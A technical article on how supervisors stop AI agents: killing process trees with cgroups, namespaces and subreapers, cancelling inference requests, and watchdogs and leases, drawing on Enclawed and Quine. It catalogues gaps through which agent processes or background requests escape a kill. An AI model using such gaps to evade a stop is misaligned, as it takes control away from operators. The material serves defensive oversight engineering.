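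The developers changed the shell tool to start each command in a new session. On Stop or a timeout, the tool sends SIGTERM to the whole process group, then SIGKILL if the group survives a short grace period. The change applies to commands on a ConnectOnion host and doesn't affect direct local calls. The developers also wrote a test that starts a real child process, records its PID, sends the same interrupt as the Stop button and checks that the PID no longer exists, whereas a test of the chat window alone would have passed even before the repair.

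### A worked example

A process group is enough for `sleep 120`, but ordinary development work can produce a tree that it does not cover. Suppose a model asks for a command that starts a database in the background, in its own session so that it won't end with the shell, and then runs a test suite against it:

```
100  supervisor
└── 200  harness                group 200, session 200
    └── 210  shell              group 200, session 200
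        ├── 220  test runner    group 200, session 200
        └── 230  database       group 230, session 230
```

Suppose the shell dies early, for instance because the harness kills only the shell when a command times out. The test runner and the database then become orphans. The table lists the processes that a supervisor would miss with each method of finding them, before and after the shell dies.

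| Method | Missed while the shell runs | Missed after the shell has died |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the harness only | 210, 220, 230 | 220, 230 |
| Signal process group 200 | 230 | 230 |
| Follow parent links from the harness | None | 220, 230 |
| Search for an inherited environment variable | None | None |
| Parent-death signal on the harness | 210, 220, 230 | 220, 230 |
| Supervisor as subreaper, then parent links | None | None |
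| PID namespace | None | None |
| Control group | None | None |

The parent-death signal is for when the supervisor itself dies. The other methods are for stopping the process tree deliberately, and those that miss no processes here can still fail in other ways.

#### Process groups and parent links

A supervisor can signal a process group with one call and no special permission. However, any process can leave its group without special permission, and many do for ordinary reasons. Background services start their own sessions, and interactive shells give each job its own group. A program that processx starts may also use processx to start others. Each of these calls `setsid`, so a signal to the first group does not reach them.

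Parent links do not change when a process changes its group. On Linux, a supervisor can read them from `/proc`, a directory where the kernel presents information about every process as files. It starts with the harness, finds its children, then their children, and so on. This finds the database as long as the shell is running. Once the shell exits, init becomes the database's parent, and the links no longer show that the database came from the agent. The supervisor must therefore finish reading the links before it kills anything, because each kill may erase links it still needs.

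#### A marker in the environment

processx can also mark the tree. It invents a random identifier and puts it in the name of an environment variable, a named setting that a process passes on to its children. To kill the tree, it searches every process on the computer for that variable. This finds orphans at any depth. It fails if a program starts its child with a clean environment, as some security-conscious tools do, or if the operating system does not let the library read other processes' environments.

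#### Subreapers

A supervisor can also keep orphans from going to init by making itself a subreaper. According to Arch Linux's manual page *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)*, the kernel gives an orphan to its nearest living ancestor that is a subreaper. If process 100 is a subreaper, the test runner and the database become its children when the shell dies, so following links from 100 still finds the whole tree.

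The build tool Bazel (2019) contains a function of about 30 lines that can kill a whole process tree. It sends SIGKILL to the process group and reaps the processes that have died. If any children of the calling process remain, it reads the kernel's list of them, kills the first one, waits 100 microseconds and repeats until there are none. When the calling process is a subreaper, it becomes the parent of each dead process's children, so the loop works down the tree. If the kernel doesn't provide the list of children, the function stops and returns 0, the same value it returns after a complete clean-up. A supervisor for agents should report that case as a failure.

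In LWN's *Comments on "Killing processes that don't want to die"* (2018), a reader discussion on a Linux news site, the programmer of a tool called `supervise` says it uses a subreaper to kill all its descendants in finite time, without special privileges. It is meant to work even on a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself. The exceptions are programs such as `sudo`, which run as another user whose processes the tool may not have permission to signal. The operator can turn on a kernel setting that stops programs from gaining privileges this way, but then the agent cannot use `sudo`.

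With this method, a supervisor that runs several agents adopts orphans from all of them, and the orphans' parent links no longer show which agent started them. The supervisor can avoid this by starting a small subreaper for each agent and placing that agent's harness beneath it.

#### PID namespaces

A PID namespace is a separate set of process numbers, and containers commonly use one. Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)* explains that the first process in a new namespace has PID 1 there and acts as its init. When that process ends, the kernel sends SIGKILL to every other process in the namespace and refuses to create new ones there, so the supervisor only has to kill PID 1. If the harness in the example is PID 1 of its own namespace, killing it also ends the test runner and the database, regardless of their parents or sessions.

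A process cannot leave its namespace or enter an outer one. Other processes in the namespace also cannot kill its init by accident, because init receives a signal from them only if it has set up a handler for that signal.

The same protection also covers signals from an outer namespace, which reach init only if it has a handler for them, except for SIGKILL and SIGSTOP. If the harness runs as PID 1 without a SIGTERM handler, SIGTERM has no effect and the grace period is wasted. The harness also becomes the parent of every orphan in the namespace, so zombies accumulate unless it reaps them. Container users often avoid both problems by running a small init program as PID 1, with the harness as its child.

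#### Control groups

A control group, or cgroup, is a group of processes that the kernel manages through a directory of special files. A new process starts in its parent's cgroup and stays there even if it changes its session or loses its parent. According to the Linux kernel documentation, writing `1` to the file `cgroup.kill` sends SIGKILL to every process in the cgroup and in any cgroups below it. The kernel also handles forks and attempts to move processes out during the kill.

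Before `cgroup.kill` existed, programs read the member list in `cgroup.procs`, killed everything on it and repeated until the list was empty. LWN readers disagreed in 2018 about whether this was enough. One said that systemd's loop ran faster than programs could fork, so nothing escaped in practice. Another objected that several forking processes could still outpace any such loop, and wanted a method that provably worked. Brauner (2021) made the loop unnecessary by adding `cgroup.kill` to the kernel. It kills processes in any PID namespace, including those in containers inside the cgroup. It also kills the process that triggered it if that process is a member, so the supervisor must stay outside the cgroup.

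With a cgroup, the whole stop is short:

```
START
  create control group G
  fork; in the copy:
      join G
      setsid
      exec harness                    # becomes 200

STOP
  send SIGTERM to every process listed in G
  wait until G is empty, at most 5 seconds
  write 1 to G/cgroup.kill            # 200, 210, 220, 230
  wait until G is empty, at most 10 seconds
  reap 200
  if G is not empty:
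      report "kill sent, processes remain"
```

G is "empty" when the `populated` entry in its `cgroup.events` file is 0, which means that neither G nor any cgroup below it contains a live process. The kernel sends a notification when this value changes, so the supervisor can wait for it instead of checking repeatedly. Unlike an exit status or a list of remembered PIDs, this value also accounts for processes that the supervisor never knew about.

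The copy joins G before it becomes the harness because a later move would leave behind any process the harness had already started. The Linux kernel documentation also advises against frequent moves, which are slow and leave memory counted under the old group.

A process can escape this method if the agent has permission to move it to another cgroup. Moving it requires write access to `cgroup.procs` in the destination and in the nearest cgroup that contains both the source and the destination. An ordinary agent lacks this access if the operator has set the permissions correctly, but an agent running as root generally has it.

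An agent's work can also run outside the cgroup without any process moving out of it. If the agent runs its tests in a Docker container, the `docker` command in the tree is only a client. Docker's background service starts the container in a different cgroup and PID namespace, and the container's processes are never descendants of the harness. Job schedulers and system services can also start work outside the cgroup. Either the supervisor needs a separate way to find this work, such as a label on every container the agent requests, or the operator must deny the agent access to these services.

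### Freezing the tree before killing it

Many supervisors do not have a cgroup at their disposal, because the computer's administrator hasn't given them one or because they run on another operating system. They have to read a list of processes and then signal them individually, and the tree can change in between. In the example:

1. The supervisor reads the tree and finds 200, 210, 220 and 230.
2. The test runner, 220, starts a new test as process 221.
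3. The supervisor kills the four processes on its list.
4. Process 221 survives as an orphan, and the links that led to it are gone.

To close this gap, the supervisor first sends SIGSTOP, which freezes a process until SIGCONT resumes it. Like SIGKILL, it runs no handler. A frozen process cannot fork, so after freezing everything it knows about, the supervisor can read the tree again and catch whatever started in the meantime. A new process may itself have forked before it froze, which is why the supervisor should repeat this until a reading turns up nothing new:

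```
known = empty
repeat:
    new = descendants(100) - known
    send SIGSTOP to new, wait until they are frozen
    add new to known
until new is empty
send SIGKILL to known
reap until no children are left
```

The supervisor has to send SIGTERM before this loop, because a frozen process cannot run its handler. SIGKILL works on frozen processes without waking them.

Freezing first also helps against a fork bomb that has filled the process table. As one LWN reader explains, each SIGKILL frees a slot that another copy can immediately take. SIGSTOP frees no slots, so a supervisor can freeze all the copies and then kill them. Freezing also reduces the risk of killing the wrong process because a PID has been reused. Frozen parents cannot reap their children, and if process 100 is a subreaper, it inherits the dead processes, whose PIDs cannot be reused until it reaps them.

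SIGSTOP is easy to undo, since any program running as the same user can send SIGCONT to the frozen processes. An agent's tools could do this by accident, for example through a job manager outside the tree that resumes every paused process. Writing `1` to `cgroup.freeze` avoids this problem because the whole cgroup stays frozen until a program with write access unfreezes it. The kernel reports in `cgroup.events` when the freeze is complete. `cgroup.kill` needs no freeze beforehand, but an operator can freeze an agent to inspect it before deciding whether to kill it.

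### Processes that do not die at once

Even SIGKILL can be delayed. When a process requests something from the kernel, such as reading a file, the kernel may have to finish the request before it can safely end the process. Linux calls this state uninterruptible sleep, and the command `ps` marks it with the letter D. It usually lasts a fraction of a second. MITRE D3FEND gives the example of an offline filesystem, which may leave the request hanging and the signal pending for a long time. If the agent was reading from a network drive when the connection failed, the process may remain until the drive is back online or somebody restarts the computer. In the worst case, the hung process also blocks the restart, and the operator has to cut the power.

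This is mostly a nuisance for an operator worried about what an agent will do next. The process runs none of its own code in the meantime, so it cannot start another command or contact the model. But the request it was waiting for, which could be a write to disk, may still finish.

A supervisor has to allow for this when it confirms a stop. Without a time limit, it may wait forever. Bazel's loop has no limit, so it would keep sending SIGKILL every 100 microseconds while a child was in this state. But if the supervisor reports success as soon as it has sent the signal, it may start a replacement agent while the old process still holds a file or a network port. The pseudocode above therefore stops waiting after ten seconds and reports that processes remain.

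### Windows and macOS

The nearest Windows equivalent of a cgroup is the job object, a kernel object to which a supervisor can assign processes. Child processes normally join their parent's job, and the supervisor can end every process in the job with one call. It can also set the job to kill its processes when the last handle to it (a program's reference to the object) closes. Windows closes a program's handles when the program ends, even in a crash, so if the supervisor holds the only handle, the job's processes end when the supervisor does.

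How much a job object covers depends on its settings. By default, processx sets its job to kill all members when the job is closed, but also to keep the members' children out of the job. The job therefore contains only the programs that processx itself started. In the example, closing it would kill the harness but not the shell, the test runner or the database. For supervising agents, it would be better to let the children join the job.

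Windows has no SIGTERM either. The processx supervisor sends the equivalent of Ctrl+C and a message to close the window, waits up to five seconds, then calls `TerminateProcess` to end the process by force. The supervisor is a small separate program, so its developers warn that antivirus software may block it.

macOS has none of the Linux mechanisms that work best, such as cgroups and PID namespaces. Searching for a marked environment variable may fail there without any error, because the system restricts access to other processes' environments, and the processx documentation tells users not to rely on it. This leaves process groups and parent links, with the gaps shown in the table. An operator who needs a more reliable stop on a Mac can run the agent in a Linux virtual machine and use a cgroup inside it, or shut down the whole machine.

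### If the supervisor dies first

If a Linux supervisor crashes, its agents become orphans too and keep running unsupervised. One remedy is the parent-death signal, which a process can ask the kernel to send it when its parent dies. The processx documentation recommends it as the most reliable way to clean up after a crash on Linux, because the kernel sends the signal and no other program has to be running.

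However, this setting can fail in several ways. Ubuntu's *PR_SET_PDEATHSIG(2const)* explains that a child does not inherit it from its parent. If the supervisor crashes, the kernel kills the harness, but the shell beneath it becomes an orphan. The kernel also treats the thread that started the child as the parent, so a supervisor that starts agents from short-lived threads may accidentally kill them while it is still running. If the parent dies just before the child requests the signal, the kernel never sends it.

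A PID namespace makes up for the first of these. If its init sets SIGKILL as its parent-death signal, the kernel kills init when the supervisor crashes, then kills everything else in the namespace. The supervisor program in processx instead runs separately from the R session that started the work. It checks every 200 milliseconds whether R still exists, and if not, it ends the processes that R has registered with it. Its list doesn't include anything those processes started themselves.

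A supervisor that restarts after a crash may be unable to stop commands that are still running. OpenClaw's *PTY and Process Supervision Plan* says that the product's supervisor records running commands only in memory, so a crash erases the record. The code has a function for finding orphans at start-up, but the developers deliberately made it do nothing in this version, to avoid the risks of a partly saved state. An operator can reduce this risk by running OpenClaw as a systemd service, since systemd keeps the service's processes in a cgroup and can clear it before a restart.

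While OpenClaw's supervisor is running, it ends the whole process tree, not just the direct child, when a user cancels a command or the command exceeds its time limit. Its developers wanted to avoid guessing which processes belong to a command, so the supervisor starts each command itself and keeps track of it. When a user removes a running session, its entry disappears from the list as soon as OpenClaw has requested termination, so the session's process may stay alive for a moment, or for longer if it is stuck in the kernel.

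### Three faults in Enclawed

Enclawed is a security runtime for AI agents. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, Metere (2026) describes a version for computing clusters, made by Metere's own company, and reports the faults found in testing. The agents ran LAMMPS, which simulates the motion of atoms. A parallel LAMMPS job consists of cooperating processes called ranks, which a separate launcher starts. Enclawed wraps each rank in a small supervisor that can freeze, resume or kill the program beneath it. In one experiment, 16 agents took the place of the ranks, and each started its own LAMMPS job.

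#### Signals that missed the simulation

The first fault was the database problem from the example. The supervisor sent its signals to the agent's process group, but the launcher ran LAMMPS under a process manager in a separate session, so a signal that froze the agent left its simulation running. Metere changed the supervisor to read the whole process tree from the parent links and signal every member. Before killing a tree, it now freezes the tree and reads it again. In a later test, the running simulations froze together with their agents.

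Parent links still have the weakness shown in the table, so a simulation whose parent had already exited could escape. A cgroup would catch it, but many clusters require administrator rights to set one up, and Metere designed Enclawed to run without them. A subreaper doesn't need those rights and would prevent most of these escapes.

#### Simulations that outlived their supervisors

In the second case, the testers simulated the removal of a security device belonging to one rank in a 16-rank LAMMPS job. That rank's supervisor killed its LAMMPS process, as intended. A parallel job cannot continue without one of its ranks, so the launcher ended the job by killing each rank's process group. The version under test had moved each LAMMPS process into a new group, so the launcher's signals killed the supervisors but left 15 LAMMPS processes running.

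processx and ConnectOnion put each child in its own process group. This is usually good practice, because the supervisor can then signal the child's group without signalling itself. In Metere's case, however, it hid the child from the cleanup done by the launcher above the supervisor. Metere solved this by leaving each LAMMPS process in its supervisor's group. The same conflict can arise whenever one process manager runs under another. Cgroups avoid it because they nest, so killing an outer cgroup also kills everything in the inner ones.

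#### Commands that kept agents alive

In the third fault, conversely, a child process kept its parent alive. An agent ran the text processor `awk` without naming a file, so `awk` waited for keyboard input that never came. The agent's process did not exit while `awk` was running, even though the model had given its final reply. Two agents in one run stayed alive this way for 941 and 1,461 seconds (about 16 and 24 minutes). A supervisor that checks only whether the agent's process exists would have counted both as still working.

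When an agent's run finishes, Enclawed now ends any background commands the agent left behind. In the final run of this experiment, every agent exited within a second of its last reply. But a leftover command may be doing the agent's assigned work. In that run, one agent started its simulation in the background and ended its turn with an empty reply. The simulation ended with the turn, and the agent never reported a result.

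## Does killing the process stop the model's reasoning?

Killing the harness stops the agent from acting through it, but the model's reasoning takes place on the inference server, usually on another machine. If the server is in the middle of a reply, it may continue until it finishes the reply or detects that the harness has gone. It then does nothing more for this agent unless another program sends a request.

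"Reasoning" here means the computation that produces the model's text. The server first runs the whole prompt through the model (prefill), then produces the reply token by token (decoding). Some models write out long working before their answer, and the server computes both in the same way. It keeps intermediate results in a KV cache to avoid reprocessing earlier tokens for every new one. If this cache is lost, the server can recompute it from the text, so the only effect is a delay.

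The harness holds the transcript, which is the record of the task so far. While the harness spends five minutes running a test suite, the server running the model computes nothing for the agent. If the supervisor kills the agent then, there is usually no reasoning to stop.

### Three levels of stopping

An operator who wants to "stop the model" could end the agent loop, cancel the request in progress, or shut down the inference server.

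| Stop | What it ends | What can continue | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the agent loop | Further requests and tool calls from that harness | The reply in progress | Anyone with permission to kill the harness, such as the supervisor |
| Cancel the request | One reply | The agent loop, which can send another request | The program that sent it, or the server's operator; sometimes another program with the same credentials |
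| Shut down the inference server | Every reply on that server | The harness, its tools, and other servers with the same model | Whoever runs the server, usually the company that sells access |

Ending the loop matters most for safety because it cuts the connection between the model's text and the agent's tools. Cancelling a request may not stop the agent if the harness survives, since the harness may treat the cancellation as a network fault and try again. Shutting down the server doesn't stop commands the agent is already running, and the harness may switch to another server. Customers of a commercial provider can't shut down its servers.

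### When the harness dies in mid-reply

When a process dies, the kernel closes its network connections and notifies the other end, usually within a fraction of a second. But a connection that a child process has inherited stays open until the child closes it or dies too. If the computer loses power, no notice goes out, and the server may detect the loss only when its data goes unacknowledged, which can take minutes.

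Whether the server stops working on a reply when the harness dies depends on how the server is programmed. vLLM, an open-source inference server, handles an ordinary request with two tasks, one to produce the reply and one to wait for a disconnection. When either task finishes, the server cancels the other, so it stops working on the reply if the harness dies. For a streamed reply, which the server sends piece by piece, the code that sends the stream also watches for a disconnection.

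SGLang, another open server, can run under Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for spreading inference over many machines. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Guide*, Dynamo aborts the SGLang request when the client disconnects. However, when prefill and decoding run on separate machines, Dynamo does not support cancellation during prefill, before the reply begins. The server may therefore finish processing the prompt after the harness has been killed.

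Each program between the harness and the model is another place where the notice can get lost. NVIDIA's *Request Cancellation Architecture* describes how, in Dynamo, the program that receives requests detects a disconnection and passes a cancellation signal to the worker machines. The engine, which runs the model, must then check for the signal and stop. Dynamo counts the signals that workers receive, but NVIDIA notes that this count does not show whether the engine aborted the request. According to a comment in the code of smg-grpc-client, a client library for vLLM, SGLang and other engines, the engine has no way to detect that it should stop if the caller drops a reply early, so the library sends an explicit abort.

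Customers of commercial models see only the provider's interface. A client cancels an ordinary response from OpenAI by closing the connection. With Anthropic's JavaScript library, a program can cancel a stream by leaving the loop that reads it or by calling an abort function. A killed harness can't do either, but the kernel closes its connection.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, lists OpenAI, Azure and Anthropic among those where closing a streaming connection immediately stops both processing and billing. AWS Bedrock, Google and Mistral are among the providers for which OpenRouter does not support this. Bedrock also sells access to Anthropic's models, so whether a model stops can depend on where the customer buys access. The list covers only requests sent through OpenRouter and may go out of date as providers change their software. An operator can test a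 setup by killing a client early in a long reply and checking how many tokens the provider bills.

Freezing a harness with SIGSTOP, unlike killing it, leaves its connection open. The kernel continues to accept data for the frozen process until its buffers fill, so nothing signals the server to stop. When Metere paused 16 agents in a test of Enclawed, one request that an agent had already sent completed during the pause.

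### Background requests

Google's *Background execution* notes that standard web requests typically close after 60 seconds, which is too short for many research tasks. Providers therefore offer background requests, in which the server immediately returns an identifier and works on the reply by itself. The client uses the identifier to check progress and collect the result.

A background request is meant to survive the loss of its client. On OpenAI's interface, the response keeps running if the connection drops, and a client that was streaming it can reconnect and resume from the last event it received. A program has to send a separate cancel call to end the response early. According to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, this call works only on responses that the client created in background mode. The two kinds of request therefore need different treatment:

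| Request | Effect of closing the connection | Effect of the cancel call |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OpenAI response | Cancels it | Not available |
| Background OpenAI response | None | Cancels it |

Google's interface also has a cancel call for background work, though the recorded status may take a moment to change because the server has to clean up first. mistral.rs' *Use the OpenAI Responses API* describes an open server with background processing and a similar cancel call, so a background reply can also keep running on the operator's own hardware after its harness has stopped.

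The practical difficulty for a supervisor is identifying which requests to cancel. It needs each request's identifier and a valid API key (the secret that authorises requests), but killing the harness may destroy the only local copy of the identifier. The harness could write every identifier to a log, but it might crash before doing so. A safer option is to route all requests through a small proxy, a program that forwards them and records each identifier as it comes back. The proxy must run outside the agent's process tree so that it survives the kill.

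```
STOP, for an agent that may use background requests
  kill the agent's process tree
  for each unfinished request in the proxy's log:
      send the cancel call
      check the status until it is final or 60 seconds pass
  report any request that has not ended
```

The kill comes first because a live harness could respond to a cancellation by sending the same request again.

A status of "cancelled" may not be conclusive either. Jha (2025) reported on a Microsoft forum that a background request to GPT-4.1 showed as cancelled when checked soon after the cancel call, but a few minutes later the same check returned "completed" and the full reply. This is one user's account of one service in July 2025, and a fault in the status display could explain part of it. Still, checking again after several minutes takes little effort.

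### Replies that no harness receives

If the server finishes a reply after the harness has died, and the reply contains a tool call to delete a directory, the call won't run because the harness that would have run it no longer exists. The customer may still have to pay for the reply's tokens.

With a background request, another program, such as a restarted harness, could still find the identifier in the harness's saved files, fetch the reply and run the deletion. OpenAI keeps background responses for about ten minutes so that clients can retrieve them, even for customers whose agreements forbid longer storage. An operator who kills an agent because of what it was about to do should therefore cancel its background requests, even if they are nearly finished.

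Tools that the provider runs are the main exception. For example, the provider's servers can run a web search while they work on the reply, without involving the local harness. Google's background tasks can also run code, browse websites and direct other agents. If such a task needs something from the client, such as permission to use a tool, it pauses with the status `requires_action`. Otherwise it continues until it finishes, fails or receives a cancel call.

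Google also offers managed agents, which can work in a remote environment on its servers. Their agent loop runs at Google, and the program on the user's computer only sends instructions and collects results. Killing that program leaves the loop running. To end it, the operator has to use Google's cancel call and rely on Google to carry it out.

### A kill in the middle of a reply, second by second

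In this example, an agent's next reply will be 1,500 tokens long and end with a tool call. Prefill takes one second, after which the server produces 50 tokens per second. A supervisor kills the agent's whole process tree at second 12, when the server has produced 550 tokens. The table compares a server that aborts the request when the client disconnects, a server that ignores the disconnection, and a background request that nobody cancels.

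| Second | Server aborts | Server ignores disconnection | Background request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prefill begins | Prefill begins | Prefill begins; the client gets an identifier |
| 1 | Decoding begins | Decoding begins | Decoding begins |
| 12 | Harness dies | Harness dies | Harness dies |
| 12.1 | Reply ends after about 555 tokens | Decoding continues | Decoding continues |
| 31 | Nothing happens | Server completes the reply and cannot deliver it | Server completes and stores the reply |
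| 60 | Nothing happens | Nothing happens | A restarted harness could fetch the reply and run its tool call |

The harness runs no tool after second 12 in any of these cases. If the server keeps generating after the disconnection, it produces 950 more tokens, which would cost about one cent at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. An operator could probably ignore this cost for a single coding agent, but it would be higher for a thousand agents or for a research task that runs for an hour.

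If the reply had included a web search on the provider's side at second 20, the search would still have run with the background request and with the server that ignores disconnection. A successful cancel call from the supervisor at second 13 would have stopped the background request after roughly 600 tokens, leaving no complete reply for a restarted harness to fetch.

### Inference servers on the operator's own computer

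An operator can also run the model locally. If the supervisor starts the harness and an inference server in the same cgroup, `cgroup.kill` ends both. The server stops even if it is partway through a token, without first having to detect that the harness has disconnected. This is the most complete way to stop a single agent, because one command ends its loop, its tools and its reasoning.

Killing the cgroup stops the server only if the server is in it. If the agent's software uses a server that was already running as a system service, or starts one through Docker, the server will survive the kill. The operator can check this beforehand by looking for the server's PID in the cgroup's member list.

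Running a separate server for each agent takes a lot of memory. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 60 gigabytes for its weights, so ten agents would need 600 gigabytes. Operators therefore have good reason to let many agents share one server, but killing a shared server to stop one agent interrupts the others. The supervisor has to kill that agent's harness and rely on the server to stop the request when the connection closes, or send an abort for that request if the server supports it.

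Some server controls look suitable for this but affect every agent. vLLM has a pause call that by default aborts all requests in progress; it can instead wait for them to finish or freeze them until somebody resumes the server. SGLang has a similar call with three modes:

- `abort` returns all pending requests to their callers immediately.
- `retract` moves running requests back to the waiting queue.
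- `in_place` pauses the server and leaves the requests as they are.

Both servers provide these calls mainly so that a training system can update the model's weights. The last two SGLang modes only pause the reasoning, and requests can continue once somebody resumes the server. SGLang requires a separate administrator key for its pause and resume calls and rejects the ordinary API key. The operator should keep this key away from the agents, because an agent that had it could interrupt the others or undo an operator's pause.

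Shutting down a shared server may not stop its replies immediately either. When an SGLang worker under Dynamo receives SIGTERM, it stops accepting new requests but lets existing ones finish during a grace period. NVIDIA designed it this way so that routine updates don't interrupt customers. In an emergency, an operator would have to abort the requests first or use SIGKILL.

### Resuming from a saved transcript

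Killing the process ends a computation but doesn't remove what is needed to restart it. The model's weights are still on the inference server, the harness is still installed, and the API key still works. If the harness saved its transcript to disk, a new process can read it and send it to the server with the next request. When the model receives the full conversation with each request, as with Codex, its input is then much the same as it would have been from the original process.

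A new process that continues from the transcript lacks anything that existed only in the old process's memory, such as variables in an open Python session. It also lacks any part of an unfinished reply that the harness hadn't saved. Servers usually choose tokens partly at random, so the model may take a different next step from the same transcript.

The timing of the last save also matters. Suppose the harness saves each tool call and its result to disk together, after the tool has finished. If the supervisor kills the agent just after it sends an email but before the save, the transcript has no record of the email, and the resumed agent may send it again. Saving the call before running it leaves a record of the call, though the agent still has to check whether the email was sent.

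Resuming is useful when a crash or a time limit ended the process. It's less helpful if the agent was doing something harmful, because the transcript still contains the instructions and misunderstandings that led to the harmful action. The operator may do better to start a new conversation, or at least resume from a point before the problem began.

The provider may hold the transcript instead. On Google's interface, a new request can continue an earlier conversation by including that conversation's identifier. Google rejects such a request while the earlier one is still running, so a restarted harness cannot take over a task in progress this way. For a managed agent, the request also specifies the remote environment, which still contains the agent's files. In Google's example, the agent creates a folder in one request and lists its contents in another, and the two requests can come from different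 local processes. The work can therefore continue from what Google stores, even if the local transcript is deleted. Removing the stored conversation record requires a delete call, which is separate from the call that cancels a running task.

### Quine's self-renewal

In Quine, Ke's system in which every agent is an operating-system process, an agent can also clear its conversation while its process keeps running under the same PID. It does this with `exec` when it nears the limit of its context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. By default, the agent then starts again with the same task and an empty conversation. If it saved notes beforehand, it can read them to learn how far the work had got.

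Ke tried this on tasks that involved finding a particular passage in a long stored conversation. With 178,000 tokens of material, an agent renewed itself nine times and made about 50 reads. With 279,000 tokens, it needed about 12 renewals and 80 reads. The agent kept its position in the input stream through each renewal, so it could continue reading where it had stopped. Quine succeeded on all three of the long samples, while a model given all the material at once failed on all three. Three samples are too few to estimate how often renewal goes wrong.

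Renewal and a kill preserve different parts of the agent:

| | After renewal with `exec` | After SIGKILL |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation in memory | Lost | Lost |
| PID | Same | A restarted agent gets a new process |
| Environment variables | Kept | Lost |
| Open input and output streams | Kept | Closed |
| Files on disk | Kept | Kept |

Notes in files survive both a renewal and a kill, but notes in environment variables survive only a renewal. In Ke's file-search experiment, some agents recorded the PIDs of their child agents, which files they had checked and what to do next. After a renewal, an agent with these notes could look for its children's results even though it didn't remember starting them.

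A supervisor should not use a PID to identify a conversation, because one PID may belong to ten successive conversations, and Quine can also use `exec` to replace the program running in the process with a different one. An operator's request to stop could be lost with the old conversation if the agent did not include it in its notes. The kernel's controls still work after `exec` because the process stays in the same cgroup, and `cgroup.kill` ends the renewed agent as it would have ended the original.

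## How does a supervisor without a model know when to stop an agent?

A supervisor without a model stops an agent when a person tells it to, or when something it can measure crosses a limit. It can count seconds, tokens, bytes and processes, and check whether two commands are identical, but it can't tell whether a command makes sense for the task. An agent that deletes the wrong folder once, using little time and few tokens, may stay within every limit. An agent that does cross a limit may already have done some harm by then.

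### Triggers that need no understanding of text

| Trigger | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Command from a person | Anything the person notices | Whatever happens while nobody is watching |
| Time limit | Runs that never finish | Harm early in the run |
| Token or money budget | Expensive loops, too many sub-agents | Cheap harmful actions |
| Memory and process limits | Memory leaks, fork bombs | Harm by small programs |
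| Silence | A crashed or hung harness | An agent that is busy doing the wrong thing |
| Repeated identical actions | Simple loops | Loops in which each command differs slightly |
| Forbidden system call | Operations the operator has banned outright | Harm through permitted calls |
| Missed heartbeat | A dead or unreachable component | A healthy component running a misguided agent |

Most of these checks are simple to program, but the details affect what they catch. For example, a time limit should count elapsed time, not processor time. An agent spends much of its run waiting for the inference server and uses hardly any processor time while it waits, so a limit of ten processor-minutes might let it run all day.

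A token budget has to count prompt tokens as well as output tokens. If the harness resends the whole conversation with every request and each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 100-step run uses 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 5.05 million prompt tokens. About three-quarters of them are used in the second half of the run. In one test of Enclawed, the runtime for computing clusters, Metere counted 3.16 million prompt tokens and only 35,305 output tokens from 16 agents.

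A supervisor that adds up the cost after each reply can exceed the budget by the cost of one reply per agent. It can avoid this by reserving the maximum cost of each request before letting it through. Enclawed's launch gate, a program that checks every agent command to start a job on the cluster, reserves computing time in the same way. If an agent asks for four machines for two hours, the gate subtracts eight node-hours from the budget before the job starts.

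Once the supervisor has set memory and process limits on the agent's cgroup, the kernel enforces them. When the agent reaches the process limit, the kernel blocks new processes but leaves the existing ones running. When it reaches the memory limit, the kernel by default kills one process in the cgroup, which may be a test runner rather than the harness. The agent then gets an error and can try again. If the operator wants either event to end the agent, the supervisor has to watch the kernel's counters and kill the whole cgroup.

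A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file or start a process. On Linux, a supervisor can attach a filter to the harness before it starts, and every child process inherits the filter. The kernel can then refuse a forbidden call or kill the process that made it, though the supervisor still has to end the rest of the process tree. Filters work well against operations that no agent should need, such as loading code into the kernel. A filter receives the call's number and raw arguments but cannot read a filename, so it can't allow deletions in only one folder.

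To detect loops, a supervisor can compare each tool call with the last few, but an agent waiting for a build to finish may have good reason to run the same status command twenty times. Comparing the results as well removes some false alarms, but during a slow build the command returns the same result until the build is done.

A supervisor also can't tell from silence alone whether an agent has hung or is waiting for a slow model. In Metere's tests, 16 agents shared a model on one graphics processor, and at the busiest point a request waited 670 seconds for a reply. In one run, a default limit of 120 seconds without output aborted most of the agents' first turns. Metere raised the limit to 900 seconds so the agents could wait for the model, but a hung request can now go unnoticed for 15 minutes.

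### Watchdogs, heartbeats and leases

A watchdog timer acts if the program it monitors stops resetting it. Symphony's five-minute rule is a software watchdog that resets whenever the agent produces an event. The reset has to come from the part being monitored. If the harness resets the timer from a separate thread, that thread may keep resetting it while the agent loop is stuck.

A heartbeat lets one machine monitor another. But when heartbeats stop arriving, the remote supervisor can't tell whether the agent has died or the connection has failed. If the connection has failed, the agent may still be working, and a kill command can't reach it.

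A lease handles this case by letting a small supervisor on the agent's side of the connection decide when to stop the agent. The supervisor holds a permission that expires unless a remote program, the grantor, renews it in response to heartbeats. If the connection fails, the permission expires and the supervisor stops the agent without further instructions.

In Enclawed, a group of coordinator programs grants the leases. Each heartbeat reports whether the machine's security device has detected tampering. It also carries a sequence number, so an attacker can't obtain another lease by resending an old heartbeat. The local supervisor checks its lease every 0.1 seconds. It pauses the agent when the lease lapses and resumes it when a new lease arrives. It kills the agent if the device reports tampering or the coordinators expel the agent. Because the local supervisor sends the heartbeats, they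 show that the supervisor and the device are working, but not whether the agent is making progress.

#### When a lease should end

The agent should stop before the grantor treats the lease as expired. Otherwise the grantor might give the job to a replacement while the old agent is still writing files. But the two programs run on different machines, and neither can measure exactly how long a message took to arrive.

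Suppose the local supervisor sends a heartbeat at time `t`, the message takes `d` seconds to reach the grantor, and the lease lasts `L` seconds. The grantor can't start counting before the heartbeat arrives, so by its count the lease ends at `t + d + L` or later. The local supervisor doesn't know `d`, but `d` can't be negative. If it counts from `t`, its lease therefore never ends after the grantor's. Subtracting a safety margin makes it end strictly earlier, which gives the rule that Metere uses:

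```
expiry = sending time of the heartbeat + lease length − safety margin
```

It would be a mistake to start counting when the grantor's reply arrives, because if the reply took three seconds, the agent could run for three seconds after the grantor's count had ended.

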